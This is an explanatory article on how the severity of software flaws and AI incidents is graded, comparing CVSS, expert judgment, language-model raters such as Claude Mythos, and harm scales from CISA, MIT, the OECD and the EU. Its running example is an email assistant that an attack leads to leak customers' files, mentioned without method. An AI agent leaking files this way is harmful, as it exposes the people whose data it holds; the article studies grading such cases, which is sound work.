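|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 735 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 19 | 2.6% |
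| Important | 4,783 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 91 | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 127 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 13 | 10.2% |
| Low | 281 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 1 | 0.4% |

The flaws that Microsoft labelled Critical had a median CVSS score of 7.8, so at least half fell below the CVSS Critical band. The average score drops only slightly from one Microsoft label to the next until Low, where it drops more. The most common score among flaws labelled Critical was 4.2, near the bottom of the CVSS Medium band, with 167 cases. All but one of these date from 2017 to 2020, and Tripwire suspects that something changed at Microsoft. Exactly 167 flaws labelled Low also scored 4.2, which is either a coincidence or a problem in the count.

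This is partly because Microsoft's labels depend heavily on whether an attacker can run code and whether the user has to do anything. CVSS bases its grade on eight questions, so a flaw that is severe by Microsoft's main criteria can still lose points on the others.

The exploitation figures give the labels little support. Attackers exploited Critical flaws at only a slightly higher rate than Important ones. The rate was highest for Moderate flaws, but it rests on just 13 cases. CVSS scores did little better, averaging 7.5 for exploited flaws and 7.0 for all flaws. The records don't include figures on damage, so they can't show whether the label or the score was right when the two disagreed.

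### Why a crude formula often beats an expert

Psychologists have studied the choice between fixed rules and expert judgment for decades in fields where researchers could check the results. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared how well clinicians and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as success in training or recovery from illness. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians.

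*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were often about equal. The advantage of formulas held across tasks, types of expert and levels of experience.

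The formulas needn't be sophisticated. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a plain sum with equal weights often beats expert judgment. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated at 0.19 with how the faculty rated them years later. An equally weighted sum of three standardised facts about each applicant correlated at 0.48. The experts still mattered because they knew which facts to include and whether each one was a good or a bad sign, but they were poor at combining them.

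Even a formula that only imitates an expert can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using personality test results. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, and most of these formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

People apply their own rules inconsistently. When they are tired or have just seen a much worse case, they grade the same facts differently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation noise. In *Noise* (2021), they describe an insurance company where different underwriters priced the same cases. Executives had expected the prices to differ by around 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

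If an expert's departures from the rule are purely random, they reduce accuracy in a predictable way:

accuracy of one grade = accuracy of the expert's rule × √(consistency)

Here accuracy is the correlation between an expert's grades and the true outcomes, and consistency is the correlation between the expert's own grades for the same cases on two occasions. Suppose a security expert follows an unspoken rule that correlates 0.6 with eventual damage, and the expert's consistency is 0.64. A single grade then correlates 0.6 × √0.64 = 0.48 with damage. A formula that copied the rule exactly would correlate 0.6 with damage, using only information the expert already has.

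The argument fails when the expert departs from the rule for a good reason. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema on a particular night. If that person has just broken a leg, anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare to be one of the formula's inputs, but when it happens, it is enough to decide the prediction.

However, people tend to see broken-leg exceptions too often, and an expert who can always override the formula may bring back most of the noise it removed. If grading too high and grading too low are equally harmful, overrides are worthwhile only when more than half of them correct a mistake. Suppose an expert changes 20 of 100 grades, correcting 6 that were wrong but introducing errors in 14 that were right. The team now has 8 more wrong grades than the formula alone would have given it.

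### Does this apply to security?

Severity grades usually can't be checked against an outcome. A prediction that a student will graduate or a patient will recover can be checked later, but a flaw that could have exposed every file in a company may never expose one. The grade also affects what happens. If a team grades a flaw Critical and repairs it that evening, no damage follows, and the grade looks exaggerated in hindsight. Researchers would have to compare flaws with similar repair times or find another way to estimate what would have happened without the repair.

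Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came to the subject from opposing sides, concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy only where the environment is regular and people get enough feedback to learn from it. A triager finds out fairly soon whether an attack works but may never find out whether High was the right label, so ten years of grading may teach them more about how their company grades incidents than about how severe the incidents are.

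Security formulas also rely on different kinds of inputs. Many of the successful formulas in psychology used inputs such as test scores, which don't depend much on who reads them. The inputs to CVSS are judgments, and in the nine-month repeat survey by Wunder and colleagues, changes in the raters' answers altered 43% of severity ratings. CVSS combines answers consistently, but any noise in those answers remains. It therefore probably has less of an advantage over experts than Grove and colleagues' figures suggest, and it might have none.

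One of their results seems relevant to bug reports. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included clinical interviews, perhaps because a vivid impression led them to give duller facts less weight. A well-made video of an assistant leaking someone's tax return might have a similar effect on a security team, though this is only an analogy.

The best argument for expert judgment is that rubrics may often omit facts that decide how severe an AI agent incident is. CVSS, for example, has no base question about persistence or financial loss, and an expert who notices either would be right to depart from the score. Nobody appears to have counted how often such facts come up. A team should seldom override the rubric if they affect one agent report in a hundred, but will have to do so regularly if they affect one in five.

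But a fact that comes up in one report out of five, unlike a broken leg, is common enough to become a question in the rubric. Overrides may therefore be useful even when it is unclear whether they improve the grades. If experts have to write down which fact missing from the rubric led them to change a grade, the rubric's maintainers can see which facts recur. Anthropic's reasons for raising a jailbreak's level are an early list of such facts.

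### Rating the parts before the whole

Structured judgment is a compromise between the two methods. Experts rate the parts of a case separately and only then give an overall grade, which no formula dictates. For the email assistant, they might rate these in order:

- how sensitive the reachable files are
- how many customers the attack could affect
- what an attacker needs in order to try it
- how often it works, and whether repeated attempts cost anything
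- whether anyone could notice or undo the damage

Each expert would compare one rating with a few agreed examples and finish it before starting the next. The experts would work alone and discuss the case afterwards, since otherwise the first confident speaker may set everyone's grade. Delaying the overall grade is meant to stop a first impression from influencing the answers, as it did for the CVSS rater who chose Physical just to get a Low score.

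The best-known evidence comes from the Israeli army in the 1950s, where Kahneman redesigned the interviews for recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which predicted almost nothing. Kahneman had them rate six traits one at a time, using factual questions about the recruit's past. The interviewers complained about being turned into robots, so he also let them close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and that the intuitive score did just as well as the sum.

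Psychiatrists and psychologists use a similar method to judge whether a patient is likely to become violent. With the HCR-20, for example, they rate 20 risk factors and then call the overall risk low, moderate or high, without having to add up the ratings. Reviews have found that clinicians may be more accurate with structured assessment than with unaided judgment, but predictions of violence remain far from reliable. Research also favours structured job interviews over unstructured ones.

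This evidence is all about predictions of people's behavior or performance, and the method seems to be untested in security. Anyone comparing rubric users with unaided experts could easily add a third group that rates the parts first. The test couldn't show whether the grades were right, but the method would at least leave a record of how each expert rated each part. Two experts who disagreed about the email assistant could then see whether they differed over the sensitivity of the files or over what a 30% success rate means.

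Anthropic's scale, like the army interviews, has separate ratings followed by an overall decision. But on Anthropic's scale the sum of the ratings sets a minimum, so an expert who thinks it is too high can't go below it. In the army interviews, the final score could be adjusted up or down. A company that trusts its graders would probably want to give them the same freedom, while one that worries about them downgrading incidents for convenience has a reason to keep the minimum.

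## Language models as severity raters

A language model can fill in a rubric's factors from a description and let the rubric's formula calculate the score, or it can examine a case and give one overall grade. Researchers have tested the first method on tens of thousands of public records. The evidence on overall grades comes mostly from Anthropic, whose models find flaws faster than people can review them. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary software. There is little evidence on AI agents beyond SkillVetBench, where the average score depended heavily on which model did the rating.

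### Filling in the CVSS answers

*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on answering the eight CVSS version 3.1 questions from the descriptions in more than 31,000 CVE entries. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3, all from 2025 or earlier. An answer counted as correct if it matched the published record. The baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

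| Question | Baseline | Weakest model | GPT-5 | Gain from combining all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 73% | 79% | 88% | 1.0 |
| Attack Complexity | 84% | 78% | 85% | 0.2 |
| Privileges Required | 50% | 58% | 72% | 0.8 |
| User Interaction | 63% | 75% | 89% | 0.2 |
| Scope | 68% | 69% | 77% | 3.1 |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 56% | 76% | 0.8 |
| Integrity | 37% | 56% | 78% | 0.4 |
| Availability | 40% | 51% | 68% | 0.3 |

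The last column gives the improvement over the best single model, in percentage points, on a fifth of the entries, which the researchers held back for testing. GPT-5 did best on every question except attack vector, where Gemini did slightly better. GPT-5 beat the baseline by 41 points on integrity but by less than one on attack complexity, where the other five models did worse than a rater who always answered Low.

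Models may also have memorized the answers. When Jafarikhah and colleagues added the CVE identifier to the prompt, accuracy rose sharply because the models could reproduce the published vector. The researchers therefore left identifiers out of the main test. But the entries date from 2019 to 2024, so their descriptions could also have been in the training data, and accuracy might be lower on newly reported flaws.

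The published answer isn't always right. NIST and Microsoft answered two questions about EchoLeak differently, so no model could have matched both organisations. The error measured in these tests includes ordinary disagreement between human raters, and part of the measured accuracy is skill at imitating one organisation's habits.

No comparably large test of the strongest models of late 2026 seems to have appeared. The newest large study, *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026), uses Phi-3.5-mini, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It was trained on NVD entries from 2022 and 2023 and tested on 36,325 entries from 2024. Splitting the data by date matters because many descriptions are near-copies of earlier ones, and a random split lets a model see almost the same text in training and in the test.

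The trained model put 69.9% of entries in the right severity band and got the whole vector right for 48.8%. About 88% of its individual answers were right in a sample of 2,000 entries. Each vector needs eight correct answers, so a rater can answer most questions correctly and still get fewer than half the vectors right.

When the model was wrong, it tended to rate severity too high. It graded 7,568 entries Critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD, and about half of its Critical grades were correct. It recognised only 11% of the Low entries, which were very rare in its training data.

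A much simpler program that only weighs the words in a description got 67.1% of the bands right, close to the language model's figure. Much of the task seems to be learning that a phrase like "SQL injection" usually goes with a certain vector. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons that are consistent with this. Small models trained on labelled entries beat GPT-4o-mini on most questions, and with enough labelled examples they beat GPT-4o as well. GPT-4o remained useful where few labels existed.

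That could become a practical problem because NIST now scores fewer vulnerabilities, so future models will have fewer NVD scores to learn from and will depend more on vendors' scores.

### Leaving the arithmetic to the formula

Models should not calculate the score themselves. When Dixit and colleagues asked Phi-3.5-mini for a vector and a score without training it first, its score matched the one calculated from its vector in 3.4% of cases. Only 20.8% of the stated scores fell in the right band. Applying the CVSS formula to the model's vectors instead put 43.5% in the right band, although the average error in points increased. After training, the stated and calculated scores were almost always the same.

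*Narratives Mislead* (2026), a study of bug bounty reports, uses the same check to tell whether a model misread the case or misapplied the formula. It compares the model's answers with the vector agreed during triage and treats an error of two or more bands as high-risk. Its test is closer to a security team's work than tests on CVE entries are, because bounty reports are longer and their writers want to persuade the reader.

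Some companies can't send unpublished code or reports to an outside model. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason to try open models that predict the severity score from the vulnerable code, before anyone has written a description.

### Why a second model adds so little

Jafarikhah and colleagues tried several ways of combining the six models' answers and kept the best method for each question, which raised average accuracy from 78.6% for GPT-5 alone to 79.5%. Combining raters works well when they make different mistakes, but these models mostly made the same ones.

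On availability, for example, the six models' error rates range from 32% to 49%. If the errors were independent, all six models would be wrong on about 0.4% of entries. Jafarikhah and colleagues report 28.7%. That may be a share of only the entries that at least one model got wrong, since their corresponding figure for attack complexity, 17.9%, is higher than GPT-5's total error rate on that question. Independent errors would give about 0.4% in either case.

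Even very different programs share errors. In Dixit and colleagues' test, the trained language model got 30.1% of severity bands wrong and the word-weighing program got 32.8% wrong. Independent errors would have coincided on 9.9% of entries, but both programs were wrong on 24.2%. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67 between their errors. As a rough guide, when raters' errors all correlate with one another to the same degree, averaging their grades is worth this many independent raters:

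effective raters = number of raters ÷ (1 + (number of raters − 1) × correlation)

Six raters with a correlation of 0.67 are equivalent to 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.67), or about 1.4, independent raters. Adding more raters wouldn't help much, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.5.

One likely cause of shared errors is that the description lacks the fact that settles the answer, so every reader has to guess, and they guess alike. Dixit and colleagues' two programs did worst on privileges, and human raters also disagreed most on privileges when NVD entries had nearly identical descriptions. The programs had learned from the same records, though, so they may also have learned the same errors. Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong link between description length and accuracy, and adding the product name and weakness type changed little.

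### Claude's grades and the 89% figure

An overall grade can rest on much more than a description. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic used its model to look for unknown flaws. The model worked in an isolated environment with a program and its source code. It read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws and, if it found one, wrote a report with a working demonstration. A second copy of the model then checked whether the report was real and interesting. This resembles how an expert would work, except that the copy checking the report had the same training as the one that wrote it.

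Security contractors reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. They gave the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. For comparison, when CVSS users rescored flaws after nine months, they matched their own earlier rating only 57% of the time.

The contractors probably saw the model's grade before choosing theirs, which would inflate the measured agreement. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude's grade is "recorded on the canonical report before any external review", and the contractors' job was to validate the reports. Anthropic doesn't say that anyone hid the grade from them. A reviewer who is torn between Medium and High may well accept the grade already recorded. Suppose reviewers who couldn't see the model's grades would match them on 80 of 100 reports, and would be torn on 10 of the other 20. If they saw and accepted the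 model's grade in those 10 cases, measured agreement would be 90%.

The 89% figure measures how often reviewers accepted the model's grade, and it may overstate how often they would have chosen the same grade without seeing it. Anthropic could measure the difference by hiding the model's grade from a random half of its reviewers.

### Why 62% measures something else

Anthropic's May 2026 *Project Glasswing* update looks much less favourable. By then, outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed 1,752 findings that the model had graded High or Critical.

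| Result of review | Findings | Share of all reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and confirmed as High or Critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but not confirmed as High or Critical | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

The 62.4% figure from May is the share of findings the model graded High or Critical that were both real and serious, so false alarms lower it. A false alarm has no true severity for a reviewer to match, and Anthropic doesn't say how it treated any false alarms among the 198. The May figure also can't include grades that were too low, because it covers only findings the model graded High or Critical.

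The May test was easier in one respect, because a finding that a reviewer lowered from Critical to High would count as a mismatch in April but as a confirmation in May. Yet even among the valid findings, only 69% stayed High or Critical, so the different definitions don't fully explain the gap. The mix of findings or the reviewers must also have changed. Anthropic was sending its most severe findings for review first, and a Critical has to drop two levels to fall below High, while a High has to drop only one.

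### Three graders on one ledger

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report to software maintainers. An entry can hold three grades, from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in advance, computed from its details and any grades recorded by then, which would reveal a later change to those grades. On 2 November 2026, the ledger had grades from both Claude and a firm for 1,868 findings.

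| Claude's grade | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The grades match in 88.0% of cases and are within one level in 97.9%, nearly the same as in April. Because so many findings are High, chance alone would produce 46% agreement, which makes kappa about 0.78. Quadratic weighted kappa is lower, at 0.73, because one side graded 17 findings Critical and the other graded them Low, or the reverse. These are under 1% of the findings but account for over a third of the total squared difference between grades.

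When Claude and the firms disagree, Claude's grade is usually higher (169 of 225 cases). The firms changed 44% of Claude's Criticals but only 6% of its other grades, so a team with few reviewers would catch the most errors per report reviewed by checking the Criticals. Anthropic says the firms tend to grade lower because they know project-specific rules that Claude can't see.

However, the ledger is a selected sample. It covers fewer than a third of the 6,009 findings that firms had confirmed as valid, because Anthropic prioritizes reporting High and Critical ones. By May, 493 valid findings had lost their High or Critical grade. The November table has only 57 such cases, so most of the known downgrades seem to be missing from it. Some may have been duplicates, or firms may have revised their grades. Selection may not be the whole explanation, since the table includes 402 findings that firms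 graded Medium, and Claude had also graded 367 of those Medium. Claude's grading could have improved, or the firms might have started relying on it more.

Maintainers disagree with Claude much more often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ledger entries that both graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them High or Critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Garrity doesn't give the number of exact matches, but maintainers must have lowered at least 40% of the findings from High or Critical to a lower grade. This is a selected sample too, since a maintainer's grade usually comes from a published advisory.

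Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports an earlier, smaller count that does include matches. The security company Echo compared Claude Mythos's grades for 27 published CVEs with independent CVSS scores and the maintainers' assessments. Thirteen grades matched, 13 were too high and one was too low. The comparison supported only one of the model's eight Critical grades.

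Two of the downgrades again concern privileges. The model rated a flaw in Temporal Server as Critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 (Low) because an attacker would need to already control a workspace holding a privileged internal credential. For a flaw in the storage software MinIO, the model's rating was Critical and an outside firm's was High, but the maintainers settled on Medium because the attacker needs an existing administrator token. Running the code can show that an attack works, but not necessarily how hard it is to get the credentials it requires.

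Nobody appears to have published a count comparing the firms' grades with the maintainers'. If the firms agreed with Claude as often on the findings that maintainers later graded, they must have graded many of those higher than the maintainers did. MinIO is one such case. The maintainers aren't a neutral standard either, since they apply their own rules and may have reasons to prefer a lower grade.

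The cause of these differences is hard to trace. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), Garrity points out that the ledger gives only labels, with no CVSS vectors, and that the three graders may not have used the same standard.

### Low, or just a bug

Raters can disagree most about whether a finding belongs on the severity scale at all. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The service graded one Medium and 44 Low. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and rated them all Low. They classed 36 of the others as ordinary bugs, said three were not bugs, and called one completely wrong.

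The service's grade was right for four of the five confirmed vulnerabilities (80%), but for only four of all 45 reports (9%). Both figures are legitimate measures of agreement, but they give very different impressions of the service. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as Low, so the same reports might have done better a year earlier. They still thought the reports were of high quality but called far too many things vulnerabilities.

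### What repeatable grades are worth

The best reason to use a model is that it might give the same case the same grade every time, which people often fail to do. That seems achievable, but no published study appears to have measured how often a current model repeats its severity grade. The nearest evidence is on the simpler question of whether code is vulnerable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran 26 prompts ten times each with four Claude models and two set-ups. On average, 81% of runs reached the most common verdict for their prompt, and only about eight of the 26 prompts got the same verdict all ten times.

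*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) suggests that the variation is mostly in doubtful cases. At one setting, Claude Opus 4.6 found the same 25 flaws from a reference list in each of five runs. But across all the models, half of the findings that weren't on the list appeared in only one run. Severity grades may behave similarly, staying stable for obvious cases and varying near the line between two bands, where the grade determines what happens next.

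A team can make a model's grades somewhat more stable by fixing the model version, the prompt and the randomness setting, and by recording the vector. This would at least stop grades from drifting with the rater's mood or workload. But when the vendor retires that model version, the whole scale may shift at once.

Stability improves a grade's accuracy only to a limited extent. In the earlier example, the inconsistent expert's single grades correlated 0.48 with damage. A perfectly repeatable model would be more accurate only if its grades had a higher correlation with damage, which nobody has measured for models. A model that overlooks privileges will do so on every run, and its consistent grades may look more trustworthy than they are.

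Repeated runs also don't count as separate opinions. If a team asks one model about the leaking email assistant five times and gets High each time, the team has one opinion and some evidence that it is stable. Asking a second model adds a little more, but probably not much if both lack the same facts. An engineer who knows how many customers have connected a file store can supply a fact that more runs would not.

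## Grading AI incidents by the harm they did

Suppose somebody has used the email attack on a real customer, a law firm, and a stranger has some of the firm's files. The person grading this incident no longer needs to know how complex the attack was or that it works on 30% of attempts. The grade depends on whom the attack hurt, how badly, how many people it affected and whether anyone can undo the damage. This should be easier than grading a vulnerability, because the grader can look at what happened instead of imagining a worst case, but the facts may be hard to get. The firm may not know which files were taken, its clients may never hear about the theft, and a database editor working from a news story knows even less.

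Grading by actual harm can also make a dangerous event look minor. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) assessed ten AI incidents, including one at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed Moltbook database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. On a five-point scale, Gomez and colleagues graded the harm done at 2 to 3 and the harm attackers could have done at 4 to 5. Both grades seem fair, since the second describes the flaw behind the incident rather than the incident itself.

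### A weighted formula

The US cybersecurity agency CISA grades cyber incidents of every kind with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS). Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, a federal agency that reports an incident gets a rating back within an hour. The grader picks an answer in each of eight categories:

- functional impact: how far the incident disrupts services
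- information impact: what data the attackers reached
- recoverability: how hard it is to restore normal operation
- observed activity: how far the attack has progressed
- location: which part of the network it has reached
- actor: who seems to be behind it
- cross-sector dependency: how much other industries rely on the victim
- potential impact: what a total loss of the victim's services would mean for the country

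Each answer has a score and each category has a weight. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the result as a weighted average between 0 and 100, which then determines a priority level with its own colour:

score = sum of (category weight × answer score) ÷ sum of weights

Only functional impact, information impact and recoverability concern damage already done. The other five categories describe the attacker, the attack's progress and what might follow, so the score is closer to a measure of risk or priority than of severity. That suits CISA, which has an hour to decide how urgent a case is and can't yet know the damage. The score is less useful for comparing past harms, because a quiet intrusion by a foreign intelligence service could outscore a hospital outage caused by an ordinary criminal.

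None of the eight categories directly measures injury to people. If a chatbot talked a user into self-harm, the incident would score low because no service would fail and no data would leak.

Outsiders can't reproduce the official scores either. The *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public calculator from NCCIC, the centre that ran the system, uses made-up values that differ from the government's. It also recommends that organisations choose options and values to fit their needs, so two organisations could follow the same method and score the same event differently.

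### A table of harms

The MIT AI Incident Tracker keeps different kinds of harm apart. It uses a language model to rate each incident in the AI Incident Database from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on every type of harm. As Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes it, the original table had ten types:

- physical harm, including death
- financial loss
- damage to property
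- damage to infrastructure
- damage to the environment
- loss of privacy
- violations of human or civil rights
- unequal treatment of different groups
- harm to democratic norms
- toxic or malicious content

The harm types come from a taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the tracker added the severity levels. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the table now has 13 types, after the addition of psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

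In the version Mylius describes, the model first summarised the reports and listed the harms. A separate request then had it rate their severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had caused misclassifications. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off, sometimes because the reports were sparse or contradicted each other.

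A table gives ten or more ratings, and anyone who wants to rank incidents has to reduce them to a single rating. The two obvious ways are to take the highest rating or the average. The next table applies both to three invented incidents, assuming that the three new harm types are all rated 1.

| Incident | Ratings | Highest | Average of 10 | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical system badly injures a patient | 4 for physical harm, 1 for the rest | 4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
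| A data leak causes many small problems | 2 for six types, 1 for the rest | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| A deepfake campaign does moderate harm of several kinds | 3 for four types, 1 for the rest | 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The injured patient ranks first by highest rating but last by average. The averages also fall when MIT adds harm types, even though the incidents haven't changed. MIT's *Harm Severity* page reports that only one incident has ever scored above 1 for environmental damage, so including that type in an average would do almost nothing except lower the scores.

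MIT lets users filter and sort incidents by their highest rating, which is the better of the two choices. But sorting this way treats a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for physical harm, and Mylius doesn't claim that they are equally bad.

A single error can also change the highest rating, though it would hardly change an average. Suppose an incident did no real harm and the rater has a 5% chance of overrating each type of harm, independently of the others. The highest of ten ratings will then be too high 40% of the time, and the highest of thirteen 49% of the time.

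### Threshold classes

Regulators often need to decide only whether a company must report an event. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) sets out three classes for harm that has happened. An AI incident involves injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or a serious form of one of those harms. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. Two further classes, hazards and serious hazards, cover harm that could happen.

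The EU AI Act has a single class, the serious incident. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes the definition, under which an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
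- serious harm to property or the environment

The item on fundamental rights omits the word "serious", so, read literally, a minor infringement of fundamental rights obligations qualifies while moderate property damage does not. The OECD requires rights violations to be serious too.

Like the highest rating in a harm table, these classes require one sufficiently bad harm, and several milder harms don't add up to one. They also don't rank incidents within a class, so one death and two hundred deaths are both serious incidents under the EU definition.

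Grading incidents by harm still requires someone to decide what "serious" means. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no measurable threshold for serious harm to health. They add that the item on fundamental rights would require someone to list every relevant obligation and work out what a breach looks like in a developer's data.

Numerical thresholds would settle some of these arguments. California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most advanced models, sets its thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues note that a breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall far below both. They prefer the EU's rules for computer failures in finance, which have lower thresholds on several measures, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000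 in losses. These rules seem a sensible model for AI incidents, if someone can count the people affected.

### How CSET dropped its severity field

Under CSET's first taxonomy, from 2021, annotators gave each incident one overall severity grade. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives the definitions and the results for the 100 incidents they classified.

| Grade | Definition, shortened | Incidents |
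|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or material damage to other interests | 12 |
| Severe | A few deaths or grave injuries, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
| Unclear | | 16 |

The scale also had a Critical grade, for many deaths or serious national or global disruption. The grades in the table cover 99 of the 100 incidents, so at most one was Critical. But annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents, and under the definitions any incident with a death should be graded Severe or above. At least one fatal incident must therefore have received a lower grade or no grade.

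The definitions also treated near harm like harm, so an accident that almost killed someone could be Severe. This avoids the Moltbook problem, but the grade then doesn't measure harm done. Annotators marked 41 incidents as harm and 15 as near misses, and said it was unclear which the other 44 were.

The second taxonomy has no overall severity grade. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists separate fields for deaths, injuries, and whether tangible harm occurred, nearly occurred or might occur later. The injury count doesn't show how badly people were hurt, because it includes every injury and a lost limb and a scraped elbow each add one.

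CSET doesn't seem to have stated why it removed the old field. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) come closest to giving a reason in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*. They planned to add severity and spread in a later version, and wrote that research into how to measure them was still going on, particularly for intangible harms such as discrimination or damage to a reputation.

Their account of the annotation work suggests why this was hard. Annotators agreed most about deaths and often disagreed about whether an intangible harm had occurred at all. In one incident, an AI camera broadcasting a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment, and others might say it caused the referee or the fans emotional distress. A scale from Minor to Critical won't help much when annotators can't agree on whether there was harm.

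The planned version doesn't appear to have followed. CSET stopped annotating incidents in June 2024, after nearly 300. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts them by how the harm came about, for example through misuse or a failure of human oversight. MIT therefore assigned severity levels to harm types that their designers had not yet found a way to grade.

### Two experts and ten incidents

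MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot that tested how well people agree when they use the ten-type table. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the AIID reports on ten incidents that MIT chose, one from each of its seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. They worked independently, followed the same instructions as the language model and used no outside information.

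Each reviewer gave every incident ten severity ratings, for a total of 100. Each reviewer also assigned every incident to one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable, and classified its causes and the kind of risk involved. The EU level describes the regulatory risk of a system's use, not how much harm an incident did.

Quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives more weight to larger disagreements, was 0.31 for severity (conventionally "fair") and 0.56 for the EU level ("moderate"). Both reviewers used a written rubric. The pilot didn't test experts grading without one, so it doesn't show whether they would agree more or less.

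The reviewers may have agreed on most of the 100 ratings despite a kappa of 0.31. Few incidents cause ten kinds of harm, so most ratings were probably 1. Suppose each reviewer gave ten ratings of 3 and ninety of 1, and four of the 3s coincided. They would match on 88 of 100 ratings, but kappa would be only 0.33. That is still a poor result, because they would disagree on 12 of the 16 ratings where either saw any harm.

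The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus answers. MIT compared these with answers from eight models: four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), two from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The tracker was using Sonnet 4.

Several models agreed with the consensus on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, most clearly Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 and Kimi K2.5. All eight models passed the human baseline on causes, and most were near it on the broad type of risk. On the detailed type, the models that fell short did so by about one incident. The models did badly on the EU risk level, where Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 had negative kappas, meaning their agreement was worse than chance.

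A model could beat the human baseline without being any better than one reviewer. MIT set the baseline by comparing two reviewers with each other, but it compared each model with a consensus, which probably contains fewer individual mistakes. If, as a rough approximation, we treat kappa as a correlation and the consensus as an average of the two reviewers, we would expect a third, equally good reviewer to score about 0.38 against the consensus, compared with 0.31 between the original two.

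To improve the EU results, MIT had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. MIT tested each one separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on all five classifications. But the clarifications came from mistakes on the same ten incidents that MIT then used to test them, so the improvement may not carry over to new incidents. MIT acknowledges this and plans to test on a separate set of incidents.

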